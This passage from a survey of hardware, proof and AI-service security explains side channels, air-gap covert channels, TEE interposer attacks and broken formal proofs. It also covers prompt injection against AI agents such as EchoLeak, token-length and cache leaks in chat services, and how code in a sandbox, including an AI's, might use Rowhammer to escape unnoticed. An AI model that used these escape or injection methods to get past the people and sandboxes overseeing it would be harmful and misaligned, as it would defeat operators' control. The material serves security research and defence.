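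With error correction enabled, the attack caused about one double error an hour on the A6000. The GPU detects a double error and shuts down, but only after about 10 milliseconds, during which the attacker's program can use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues gained extra privileges this way. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how corrupted GPU page tables led to control of the main processor, even with an IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. The GPU's driver runs in the kernel and trusts the data the GPU sends.

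### Power, radio and sound

In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed how to find a secret key from the current that a chip draws. Their targets included smart cards, such as bank cards with chips. Sometimes one recording of the current is enough, because squaring and multiplication can look different in it. Their main method, differential power analysis, works even when the effect on the current is far too small to see.

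The DES cipher, for example, has a 56-bit key. The last round of the calculation uses 48 of these bits, in eight groups of six. The attacker records the chip's current during many encryptions and guesses one group, which has only 64 possible values. For each recording, the attacker uses the guess to predict one bit that the chip handled during the calculation. The attacker then sorts the recordings into two piles by whether the predicted bit is 0 or 1, and subtracts the average of one pile from the average of the other. A wrong guess sorts the recordings almost at random, so the difference is close to zero, while the right guess produces a spike at each moment when the chip used that bit. Testing every value for all eight groups takes 512 guesses, and the attacker can find the remaining eight bits by trying all 256 possibilities.

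Noise only increases the number of recordings the attacker needs. If the noise in one recording has a standard deviation of σ and *n* recordings are split into two equal piles, the difference between the piles' averages has a standard error of 2σ/√*n*. If σ is ten times the effect of the bit, then with 10,000 recordings the effect is five times the standard error, which is easy to detect.

For years, inferring secrets from a chip's power use seemed to require a probe on its power supply. Then processor makers built in power meters that software could read. *PLATYPUS* (2020) recovered cryptographic keys through Intel's meter, which Linux let any user read. *Hertzbleed* (2022) needed no meter. Modern processors change their clock speed according to the power they use, so a difference in power use becomes a difference in running time, which an attacker can measure over a network. This happens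 even if the program always takes the same number of steps, which had been the standard remedy for timing leaks.

*TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, an internal history from the US National Security Agency, traces the older problem of radio leaks to the Second World War, when an engineer at Bell Laboratories noticed that an oscilloscope across the room jumped each time a cipher machine advanced a step. To convince a sceptical army, the engineers listened from a building about 80 feet away and recovered about three quarters of the secret text. After the war people largely forgot the problem, and the CIA rediscovered it in 1951. Most of this stayed secret, so civilian designers could not have listed it as a threat. In 1985 Wim van Eck published a way to reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions, using little more than a television set.

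Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered 4,096-bit RSA keys from laptops in under an hour by recording the sound the laptops made (*RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, 2014). A microphone picks up vibrations of some tens of thousands of cycles per second, while a processor runs through billions, so it can't pick out individual operations. They therefore sent the laptop chosen messages to decrypt. Depending on one bit of the key, each message made the laptop repeat one of two kinds of calculation for long enough to change the hum of its power circuits. A phone next to the laptop could record this, as could a better microphone four metres away.

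### Out of a computer with no network

Operators of very sensitive systems often use an air gap, meaning that no cable or wireless link connects the computer to anything outside. Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have published many covert channels that cross air gaps. AirHopper (2014) uses the video cable as a radio transmitter, BitWhisper (2015) uses heat, Fansmitter (2016) varies the speed of the cooling fan, and RAMBO (2024) produces radio signals by reading and writing memory in a pattern. The table gives the best rate and the longest range they reported, though a single transmission may not achieve both. The last two columns are calculated from the best rate.

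| Channel | Receiver | Longest range | Best rate | 256-bit key | 1 gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper | Phone with an FM radio | 7 m | 60 bytes per second | Half a second | 6 months |
| RAMBO | Software-controlled radio | 7 m | 1,000 bits per second | A quarter of a second | 3 months |
| Fansmitter | Phone's microphone | 8 m | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes | 1,000 years |
| BitWhisper | Neighbouring computer's heat sensors | 40 cm | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 114,000 years |

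All four need malicious code on the isolated computer to produce the signal, and a receiver within range. Against most operators, the attacker's main difficulty is getting the code onto the computer, which may require bribing someone or infecting a memory stick. Once there, the code can also do harm without sending anything. An operator who isolates a program because she does not trust it has put the code on the computer herself. Her protection then depends on whether a receiver is in range and how much data the slow channel can carry.

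### Attacks that the vendors had excluded

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor intended to protect a program even from the machine's owner. It encrypts the program's memory and can produce an attestation, a signed statement that the program is running on genuine, up-to-date protected hardware. Customers use TEEs to run private workloads, including AI models, on other people's computers.

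In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise an attack they disclosed in October 2025. They put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's memory module and its slot, and recorded the data passing through. The data are encrypted, but on current servers the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted text. When the TEE signs an attestation, it repeatedly looks up entries in a small table, and a secret number determines which ones. The researchers recognised each entry by its encrypted form and worked out the attestation signing key from a single signature. They could then forge attestations for unprotected programs, and they ran unprotected GPU workloads that still passed NVIDIA's checks.

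The vendors had already considered attackers with physical access and excluded them. Intel traces the exclusion to a paper it published in 2021, and its later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), leaves it unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix because AMD also excludes physical attacks. The exclusion also let Intel use a form of encryption that could cover more memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers resisted such attacks by producing different encrypted text on every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up so that servers could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

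The vendors described this attack in their documents but left defending against it to others, and some customers built systems in which nobody did. More imagination would not have prevented this failure. Many blockchain projects used TEEs so that their users would not have to trust the computer's owner, and let anyone with a valid attestation join. Some projects acknowledged physical attacks but argued that these needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. An earlier estimate had put the cost at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts.

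The cost of these attacks has kept falling. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September 2026, describes an interposer that discards writes to memory. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts its price at under $200. An older trick made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, but DDR5 made that impractical, so DDRop uses the memory's error handling instead. The interposer corrupts a write command so that the memory module rejects it, then suppresses the alert that would have told the processor. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypt correctly because the encryption does not show whether data are current. On Intel's system this was enough to forge attestations. Intel and AMD again replied that the attack was outside their threat models.

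Written exclusions are easy to revisit, and AMD has begun to revisit some of its own. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists fixes for an attack that is out of scope because it needs physical access. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that some specialised AMD chips will carry a second layer of silicon that detects tampering, with samples due in the second half of 2027. For existing servers, TEE Anchor proposes checking which organisation manages a machine, so that customers can avoid owners they do not trust.

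Restricting physical access to the motherboard does not protect every secret in it, however. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to use software alone to extract a root secret that underlies the attestations of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

### Circuits that nobody designed

All these attacks came from people who understood the physics. Two experiments suggest that a search can find useful physical effects without understanding anything.

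Adrian Thompson described the first in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, and he used a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire. The computer started with random designs for a block of 100 cells, tested each on the real chip, kept the best, and made new ones by mixing and slightly changing them. After a few thousand generations the circuit worked. It had no clock to keep time, which an engineer would normally have wanted, and it used fewer than 40 of the cells. Some of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. They probably acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The design worked less well on another part of the same chip, and it was sensitive to temperature.

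Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a similar method to look for an oscillator, a circuit that produces its own regular signal. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) reports that some of the winning circuits did not oscillate. They picked up radio waves from nearby computers, using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial, and amplified them. The search found this solution without being given a radio or any information about radio waves, using only a score for the output and tests on a real circuit.

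That condition matters because the search could not have found the radio in a simulator without radio waves. Thompson had also deliberately dropped the usual design restrictions to see what evolution would do without them, so he expected some surprise of this kind. A program in a virtual machine still gets some feedback from the hardware, mainly timings and errors, but it is much weaker. Thompson's circuit performed poorly elsewhere, but that would not hinder an attacker who only has to beat the machine it is running on.

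### Slow, fragile, and mostly seen in laboratories

Criminals seem to have made little use of most of these attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. Flashbots, the company behind one of the systems that Chuang and colleagues attacked, replied that the researchers had broken a test version in a laboratory and that its threat model did not need to change. Attackers take the easiest route, and stealing a password is usually easier than putting a radio receiver in the car park. This explains why such attacks are rare, but it is less reassuring for a sandbox, which is meant to block the easy routes.

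AirHopper's slowness protects large files but not keys or passwords. At its best rate, sending a terabyte, roughly the size of a large AI model, would take more than 500 years. The fragility of physical attacks is less reassuring, because an unreliable attack can improve quickly. GPU Rowhammer went from 16 bit flips per gigabyte to more than 100,000 in little over a year, on the same model of hardware, once people understood the memory better.

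The need for physical access is the most useful of the three limits. An AI system in a virtual machine cannot fit an interposer or hold a probe to a power line without a person's help. TEE attacks therefore matter mainly to an operator who wants to protect a model from whoever owns the servers. Rowhammer, however, requires only the right to run code. GPUThor assumes an attacker with no special privileges who can start programs on the GPU, and operators give that right to any agent they ask to train or test models.

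Such an attack would probably leave signs. The GPU counts the errors it corrects, shuts down after a double error, and reports itself as defective after nine double errors in one memory bank. An operator who investigated every such crash would have a good chance of catching the attempt. But she might instead assume the card was faulty and order a new one. Rowhammer stayed off the list of attacks until 2014 because people also mistook its errors for hardware faults.

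## Systems proved secure and then attacked

Most of the machines vulnerable to Spectre and Rowhammer had no security proof. The few systems that have one are the strongest test of whether defenders can rule out every attack, because a proof covers even attacks that nobody thought to list. Researchers have still broken several of these systems, usually without finding a mistake in the mathematics.

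### What a proof covers

A security proof shows that, in a model of the system, no sequence of the attacker's permitted actions can break a stated property. The proof relies on the model, the property and the description of the attacker, and also on a trusted computing base, which usually includes the processor, the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code) and the program that checks the proof.

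Even if the theorem is true, the real system can be insecure for three reasons:

- The implementation departs from the model. In the shared-folder example, the real file-sharing service might accept a file name that the service in the model rejects.
- An assumption about the trusted computing base is false. The compiler might delete an instruction whose only purpose was to hide a secret.
- The attacker can do more than the model allows. The guest might have a clock when the attacker in the model has none.

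### A proof that interrupts leak nothing

Sancus is an experimental security design for the small, cheap processors in sensors and car parts. It keeps a program and its data in an enclave, a region of memory that other software can enter only at one fixed point. It is meant to protect the enclave even if an attacker controls all the other software, including the operating system.

Sancus originally switched off interrupts while an enclave was running. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor pause its current program and run another piece of code, called a handler. Switching interrupts off stops an attacker from using them to spy on the enclave, but it also lets an enclave stuck in a loop freeze the whole device.

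Suppose an enclave checks a password. If the password is right, the enclave stores a value with one 4-cycle instruction. If it is wrong, the enclave runs two 1-cycle instructions that do nothing and then a 2-cycle jump. The program takes 18 cycles either way, so timing the whole run reveals nothing. But the attacker can set a timer to interrupt the enclave just after it compares the passwords. The processor finishes its current instruction before it starts the interrupt handler, so the handler starts later if the password is right and that instruction is the 4-cycle store.

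*Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (Busi, Noorman and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of Sancus that allows interrupts but delays the interrupt handler so that it always starts after the same number of cycles, whatever the enclave was doing. The paper proves a property called full abstraction, which means that if an attacker without interrupts cannot tell two enclaves apart, an attacker with interrupts cannot either.

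This theorem does not rule out leaks that an enclave already has without interrupts. For example, if an enclave takes different total times to process a right password and a wrong one, its programmer has to fix that leak. The model has only one enclave, and every instruction takes a known, fixed time. The attacker controls all the unprotected memory and one device connected to the processor, and can use the device as a very precise timer.

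### Where the processor departed from the model

Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, then attacked a simulation of the actual processor design. Van Bulck and Piessens had helped to write the 2020 proof, so they knew the system unusually well. They found seven differences between the model and the processor, which Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, list as follows:

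| In the model | In the processor |
|---|---|
| The first instruction after an interrupt takes its usual time | It takes one cycle longer |
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | One takes 7 |
| An attacker can resume an interrupted enclave only once | The attacker can resume it repeatedly |
| The interrupt handler cannot restart the enclave | It can |
| Only one enclave exists | Software can create several |
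| An enclave cannot access unprotected memory | It can |
| An enclave cannot change how interrupts behave | It can |

The two timing differences defeat the added delay because the designers calculated it from the wrong instruction times. Access to unprotected memory also allows an attack that does not need timing. Suppose an enclave writes 42 to unprotected memory and then idles for a cycle if its secret is 0, but idles first and then writes 42 if its secret is 1. The memory contains 42 in both cases once the enclave finishes, but an attacker who interrupts it after one cycle sees 42 only if the secret is 0.

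Bognar and colleagues also found an attack that requires a more capable attacker than the model assumed. Many devices use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write memory without involving the processor. A DMA device cannot read the enclave's memory, but it shares the wires that lead to memory, so its requests take longer when the enclave is using them. By timing its requests, the device can work out when the enclave accesses memory. This can distinguish two branches that take equal time but access memory at different moments. The device in the 2020 model communicated with the processor through two special instructions and could not time memory requests in this way.

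Bognar and colleagues supplied patches, but warned that these fixed only the flaws they had found and that others might remain. Busi and colleagues later confirmed this with a tool called ALVIE, which automatically builds a model by running many short programs on a simulation generated from the processor's design files. It then checks whether an attacker could tell a secret of 0 from a secret of 1. ALVIE rediscovered six of the seven differences and confirmed, with high statistical confidence, that the patches for those six worked.

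It also found two new differences between the model and the real processor. In the model, a forbidden memory access by the enclave raises an exception, which makes the processor run a special handler, but the real processor restarted instead. The enclave could also restart the processor deliberately, which the model forbids. If the enclave causes a restart early in one branch and late in the other, an attacker can schedule an interrupt between the two moments and see whether its handler runs.

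ALVIE's user still has to list the actions that the attacker and the enclave can take. The tool missed the seventh difference because it could not yet create several enclaves, and it did not test for the DMA attack. Its statistical guarantee, like that of the Good-Turing method, covers only randomly chosen tests.

### A mistake in the proof itself

ALVIE's developers recommended fixing the two new flaws by making the processor raise an exception, as the model did. But in 2024, Busi, Degano and colleagues found in *Exceptions Prove the Rule* that the model handled exceptions wrongly and that the 2020 theorem was false. Even a processor that matched the model perfectly would have had the same leak as the model.

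Their counterexample is an enclave that tests a secret and then tries to write to unprotected memory, which is forbidden. If the secret is zero, the enclave attempts the write immediately with a 6-cycle instruction. Otherwise it runs two 1-cycle instructions that do nothing, then attempts the write with a 4-cycle instruction. The processor raises the exception when the forbidden instruction ends, which is 6 cycles after the test in both cases, so an attacker who can't use interrupts learns nothing about the secret.

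An attacker who can use interrupts sets the timer to go off immediately after the test. If the secret is not zero, the current instruction lasts only one cycle, and the interrupt handler runs before any exception occurs. If the secret is zero, the interrupt waits for the 6-cycle instruction to finish. By then an exception has occurred and takes priority, so the exception handler runs instead. The attacker controls both handlers and can see which one ran. Busi and colleagues confirmed the attack on the published processor design.

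Their repair starts the exception handler a fixed 6 cycles after the forbidden instruction begins. In the counterexample, the handler now starts 6 cycles after the test if the secret is zero and 8 cycles after it otherwise. The enclave still leaks its secret, but an attacker can now see the leak even without interrupts, so the programmer is again responsible for it. Full abstraction requires only that interrupts give the attacker nothing extra, and they no longer do.

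The repair is sound engineering, since a programmer can test for a leak that shows up without interrupts. But it also makes the phrase "provably secure" easy to misread, because the designers restored the security property by making one program leak to more attackers. In the slides for *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, the researchers caution that their argument for the repair is not yet a proof, and that proving it would require reworking part of the original proof. They also recommend checking such proofs by computer, since people wrote and checked the 2020 proof by hand.

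### VRASED and a comparison that stops early

Bognar and colleagues also attacked VRASED, a design that lets a small device prove to a distant computer that it is running the right software. The distant computer sends a random challenge. A trusted program on the device calculates a short code from the challenge, a secret key and the contents of the memory, and the distant computer checks the code. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) presents a proof, partly checked by computer, that other software on the device never obtains the key. The proof also covers timing leaks, on the grounds that the trusted program's behaviour does not depend on secrets.

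An extended version, VRASED+, also checks that each request comes from the distant computer. It calculates the code that a genuine request should contain and compares it with the code received. The comparison used the standard library function memcmp, which stops at the first byte that differs. Bognar and colleagues showed that an attacker who times the comparison can find the correct code one byte at a time. With a 32-byte code, this takes at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses instead of up to 2²⁵⁶. The attack forges a request without revealing the key, so it does not contradict the theorem about the key. But the assumption that the trusted program's timing does not depend on secrets was false for the extended version.

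The developers replaced memcmp with secure_memcmp, which always examines every byte. *Wait a Cycle* (Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck, 2025) found that the new function's running time still leaked information. The function does more work for each byte until it reaches the first mismatch, so it took 60 cycles when no bytes were correct and 76 when one was. It also takes longer when the guessed byte is too low than when it is too high, so an attacker can halve the range of possible values with each guess and find a 32-byte code in about 256 guesses. Three other designs with formal security arguments contained copies of the function.

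Van Dijck and colleagues found similar leaks in compiled code and in hardware. On a 16-bit processor, one common compiler translated a comparison of two 64-bit numbers into smaller comparisons that stop at the first difference. This affected LEIA, which authenticates messages in cars and whose protocol has a security proof. The encryption hardware in Sancus also compared codes 16 bits at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. The researchers used this to inject forged messages into a system whose designers had sketched a proof that it accepts only authentic ones. Both proofs relied on the assumption that a comparison reveals only whether two values are equal.

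One extra bit of storage fixed the leak in the Sancus hardware by holding the result until the comparison ended. The repaired circuit used slightly less logic than the original. The designers had not considered how long the comparison took, since many researchers assumed that such simple processors had little timing variation to exploit.

### Bugs around verified software

These studies looked at small processors, and most of their proofs were about secrecy. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined distributed systems, larger software that runs on several computers and has to keep its data consistent even if some of them fail. They reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers.

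Eleven of the sixteen bugs were in the unverified layer that connects the verified code to the operating system and the network. Three were in the specifications, so the programs met them but did not do what their users wanted. Two were in the verification tools, and because of one of them, a tool would report success even if the program that searches for proofs had crashed. None was in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right.

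Most of the 16 bugs therefore came from false assumptions about the code and tools surrounding the proof. For example, Chapar's proof assumed that each message arrives only once, but its network protocol could deliver a message twice. A tester could find this bug without any new idea, by listing what the verified code expected from the network and testing each item. The study gives good evidence that verification worked where the developers applied it, although three systems are a small sample.

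### A secret key installed twice

WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, described an attack on the handshake called KRACK.

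After receiving the third message, the phone installs the key, sets its packet counter to the starting value and sends the fourth message. If the access point does not receive the fourth message, it resends the third. Many phones installed the same key again and reset the counter when they received the repeated message. An attacker within radio range could cause this by blocking the fourth message.

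The phone encrypts each packet by combining it with a keystream, a string of bits that depends on the key and the counter, so resetting the counter with the same key makes the phone reuse keystreams. If it encrypts two packets *p*₁ and *p*₂ with the same keystream *k*, it transmits *p*₁ ⊕ *k* and *p*₂ ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining the two transmissions cancels *k* and leaves *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂. An attacker who can guess one packet, such as a standard request for a web page, can read the other.

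Both properties that He and colleagues proved still hold during the attack. The attacker never learns the key and does not impersonate either side in the handshake. But their model did not specify when a device installs the key, so it could not represent a second installation. Many of the phones that reinstalled the key were following the Wi-Fi standard.

The access point resends the third message because radio links lose packets. *Mind the Gap* (Cohn-Gordon and Cremers, 2017), a survey of secure messaging, similarly names trade-offs made for reliability as one reason why real protocols differ from those proved secure. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) later added key installation to a much more detailed model of WPA2 and proved that the repaired protocol resists attacks like KRACK. Researchers can therefore extend a proof to cover a new class of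 attack, but here they did so only after someone had found it.

### What seL4 proves and what it leaves out

The best-known verified system is seL4. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and it controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave as their specification requires. Testing had found 16 defects in this code, and work on the proof found another 144.

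The proof rules out whole classes of attack. No request can make the C code write past the end of a buffer, follow an invalid pointer or run instructions supplied by an attacker. In 2013, Murray and colleagues extended the result by proving that a suitably configured seL4 prevents programs in one partition from passing information to another through anything the kernel stores.

A 2015 test gives some evidence that these results matter outside the model. The US defence research agency DARPA had put seL4 on the computer of an unmanned helicopter. Professional attackers had six weeks and full control of a virtual machine running on top of the kernel, but could not break out of it to reach the flight controls. The test was short and shows only that one team did not find a way out. Still, the attackers were in the same position as the guest in the shared-folder example, and they had better access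 than most real attackers would have.

The developers of seL4 are unusually clear about what their proofs assume. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the hardware were all correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the machine code against the C code. The proofs still assume that the processor and memory work as specified, so they do not cover a bit flipped by Rowhammer. They also assume that no untrusted device uses DMA freely. They do not cover timing either, because the model has no clock.

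To measure how much this last omission matters, Cock, Ge and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of observations of timing channels on seL4 (*The Last Mile*, 2014). Known defences worked very well on processors from a few generations earlier but less well on newer ones, which had also introduced new channels. A defender who relied on measurements from the older processors would have been wrong about the newer ones, even though neither the kernel nor its proof had changed.

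### Adding time to the proof

In *Time Protection* (2019), Ge, Yarom and colleagues proposed that an operating system should prevent programs from affecting each other's timing, just as it prevents them from reading each other's memory. Their version of seL4 does this in four ways:

1. It gives each partition its own share of the large caches.
2. It gives each partition its own copy of the kernel, so that programs in different partitions do not leave traces in shared kernel code.
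3. When it switches between partitions, it clears the small caches and predictors that it cannot divide.
4. It makes every switch take the same time, because clearing a cache takes longer if the previous program changed more of the data in it.

Heiser, Klein and Murray argue in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) that time protection can be proved without an exact model of every cache and predictor, whose details manufacturers keep secret. The proof can let the time an instruction takes depend on the processor's hidden state in any way. If the kernel divides or clears every part of that state, nothing one partition does can affect another's timing. Buckley, Sison and colleagues developed this idea into a formal model in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) and designed it to connect with the existing seL4 proofs.

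This covers timing attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they use hidden state that the kernel has divided or cleared. It still assumes that the hardware has no other such state, and Ge and colleagues found that commercial processors did not give software a way to clear all of it. Their design also does not protect programs that run at the same time on different cores and compete for the connection to memory. The DMA attack on Sancus exploits the same kind of competition.

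Athalye's thesis, *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024), presents a way to prove that a system has no timing leaks, from the application's specification down to the circuit that runs it. Such a proof should cover leaks caused by the compiler and the processor's internal design, which were outside the proofs that Van Dijck and colleagues studied. Because it concerns only timing, it doesn't cover leaks through power use or radio emissions.

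### Two kinds of evidence

Bognar and colleagues distinguish the deductive evidence of proofs from the inductive evidence of attack research. A proof can rule out every attack in a class, and attacking the machine tests whether the machine matches the model used in the proof. *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* (2025) describes the benefit of proofs as ensuring the absence of "defined classes" of attack, and argues that models need to capture the compiled machine code.

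AI systems are now reducing the human work needed to produce proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents did most of the proof work for a collection of encryption software. The developers did not have to trust the agents, because a separate program checks each proof. However, they verified only that the software computes the right results, and they rely on tests of the compiled programs to find known timing leaks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. The proofs do not cover timing leaks or compiler errors, and people still have to check that each specification describes what they want.

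If proofs become routine, more of the remaining flaws will probably be in specifications and assumptions, as they were in the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied. Bognar and colleagues found their attacks on Sancus largely by hand, by looking for behaviour that would invalidate the assumptions behind the 2020 model. This method works less well for assumptions that nobody has noticed. The 2005 proof for WPA2 did not include the assumption that a device installs each key only once, so a researcher who tested every listed assumption could still have missed KRACK.

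## Attacks on AI models that designers did not foresee

The WPA2 handshake and the seL4 kernel had written specifications, so researchers could check whether an implementation did what its designers intended. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody writes down what it should do with every possible input. The services built around these models are more conventional, and some of the attacks on them were already used against other systems.

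### Two assumptions about inputs

In 2013, researchers found that they could make an image classifier give the wrong label by changing an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Designers had assumed that a classifier that did well on ordinary test images would treat two nearly identical images alike. Ordinary tests missed these altered images, which became known as adversarial examples, because the tests use typical images, while an attacker searches for the rare change that alters the label. Defenders still had no dependable remedy by late 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of known, simple attacks regularly break defences published at leading conferences.

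A language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it has to work on as one stream of text. Developers assumed that the model would follow the instructions and only process the rest. In 2022, users showed that they could type new instructions where the developer expected data, and the model would follow them. The programmer Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described an indirect form, in which the instructions come from a web page or an email that the model reads on the user's behalf.

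Databases had a similar problem, and programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate them inside a language model. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used AI agents, one of them designed mainly for security, and found that all four still put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, the text the model reads before it answers.

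### Reading an encrypted answer by its length

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chat services often send each token as soon as the model produces it, so that the user can start reading. Encryption hides the content of a message but adds only a fixed amount to its length, so anyone who can watch the network can work out how long each token is. If each word in "I have an itchy rash." is one token that includes any space before it, and the full stop is another token, the lengths are 1, 5, 3, 6, 5 and 1. Some services send the whole answer so far each time, so the eavesdropper subtracts the length of each message from the length of the next.

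Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, found this leak in 11 of the 16 services they examined. Lengths alone leave many possibilities. For example, there are nearly 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ____ and a ____" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. But AI assistants have a predictable style and reuse many phrases, so Weiss and colleagues trained two small language models to translate lengths into text. The first predicts the opening segment of an answer, roughly a sentence. The second predicts each later segment, using the predicted text of the previous segment as context. Each model generates several candidates and selects the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

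They tested the method on 10,000 answers from GPT-4 and scored the meaning of each guess against the original, with 1 for a perfect match:

| Result | Opening segment | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5 (counted as a success) | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Similarity above 0.9 | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Every character correct | 13.8% | 0.3% |

The paper's abstract presents the 55 and 29 percent figures as shares of responses, but they apply only to opening segments. The threshold for success is also generous. For example, a guess that certain foods help with "weight loss and inflammation" counted as a success, although the original said "mental focus and productivity". An eavesdropper would have learned that the user asked about food but been wrong about the reason.

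On real network traffic, the success rate for opening segments ranged from 18 percent, for an OpenAI service that sent tokens in pairs, to 53 percent. Attackers also need samples of the assistant's writing. When Weiss and colleagues trained their model on general web text instead, the success rate fell to about 5 percent. But samples are easy to get because anyone can open an account and ask questions.

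They proposed three fixes: adding a random amount of padding to each message, sending tokens in groups, and sending the whole answer at once. The last hides individual token lengths completely, but the user has to wait until the answer is finished. The internet company Cloudflare adopted random padding in March 2024.

### Recognising the topic

An eavesdropper may only want to know what a conversation is about. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that this easier task is possible even with some services that group their tokens. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and put each version to 28 language models 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each answer, they recorded the sizes of the encrypted packets and the time between them, then trained classifiers to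 recognise the money-laundering questions. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100 percent if the classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm. They said random guessing would score about 50 percent. The best classifier scored above 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest result was 71 percent. Packet sizes alone were enough in most cases. Alibaba's models sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, but the classifiers scored 99 percent on them.

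Few conversations are about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results for one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected 100 percent precision while catching 5 to 20 percent of the targets. That precision is much less certain than it sounds, because it means that no ordinary question in the test raised a false alarm, and other numbers in the same table imply that each test included only about 2,300 of them. The true rate could still be one false alarm in 800. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce about 13 false alarms, and a classifier that caught a fifth of the targets would have a precision below 2 percent. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections conservatively.

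The choice of ordinary questions also made the task easier. A question about whether money laundering is legal gets an answer in the style of legal advice, but few of the Quora questions would. The experiment does not show whether a classifier could distinguish money laundering from tax evasion. But an eavesdropper with more data would do better, since accuracy was still rising at the largest amount of training data tested. Someone who watched the same person for weeks could also combine many weak signals.

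McDonald and Bar Or tested three fixes on models that were especially hard to protect:

| Fix | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% |

In simulations, grouping worked much better for most of the other models. Random padding hides the length of each token, but it leaves the timing and probably some of the pattern in the total length. A service could remove both by sending packets of equal size at a steady rate, but this would use considerably more bandwidth and add considerable delay.

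OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October 2025. The scores for the 28 models predate these changes. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

This attack required no new idea about encryption. Weiss and colleagues cite a 2015 attack that revealed password lengths from encrypted web traffic and a 2019 attack that reconstructed search queries from keystroke timing. Designers of chat services could have looked up this class of attack. They sent responses one token at a time because it made the services pleasant to use.

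### A cache that other customers can time

Before a language model answers, it has to process the whole prompt (the text it has received). Many services save this work in a cache and reuse it when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the answer arrives sooner. If customers share the cache, one customer can infer from a fast answer that another has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The leak works like the processor-cache attacks, except that the attacker times an answer from a remote service instead of a memory read.

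*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this leak. One account, playing the victim, sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account sends a prompt that shares the first 95 percent and measures the time until the first token arrives. It also times prompts of new random letters, which cannot be cached already. After 250 measurements of each kind, a statistical test shows whether the two sets of times differ. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

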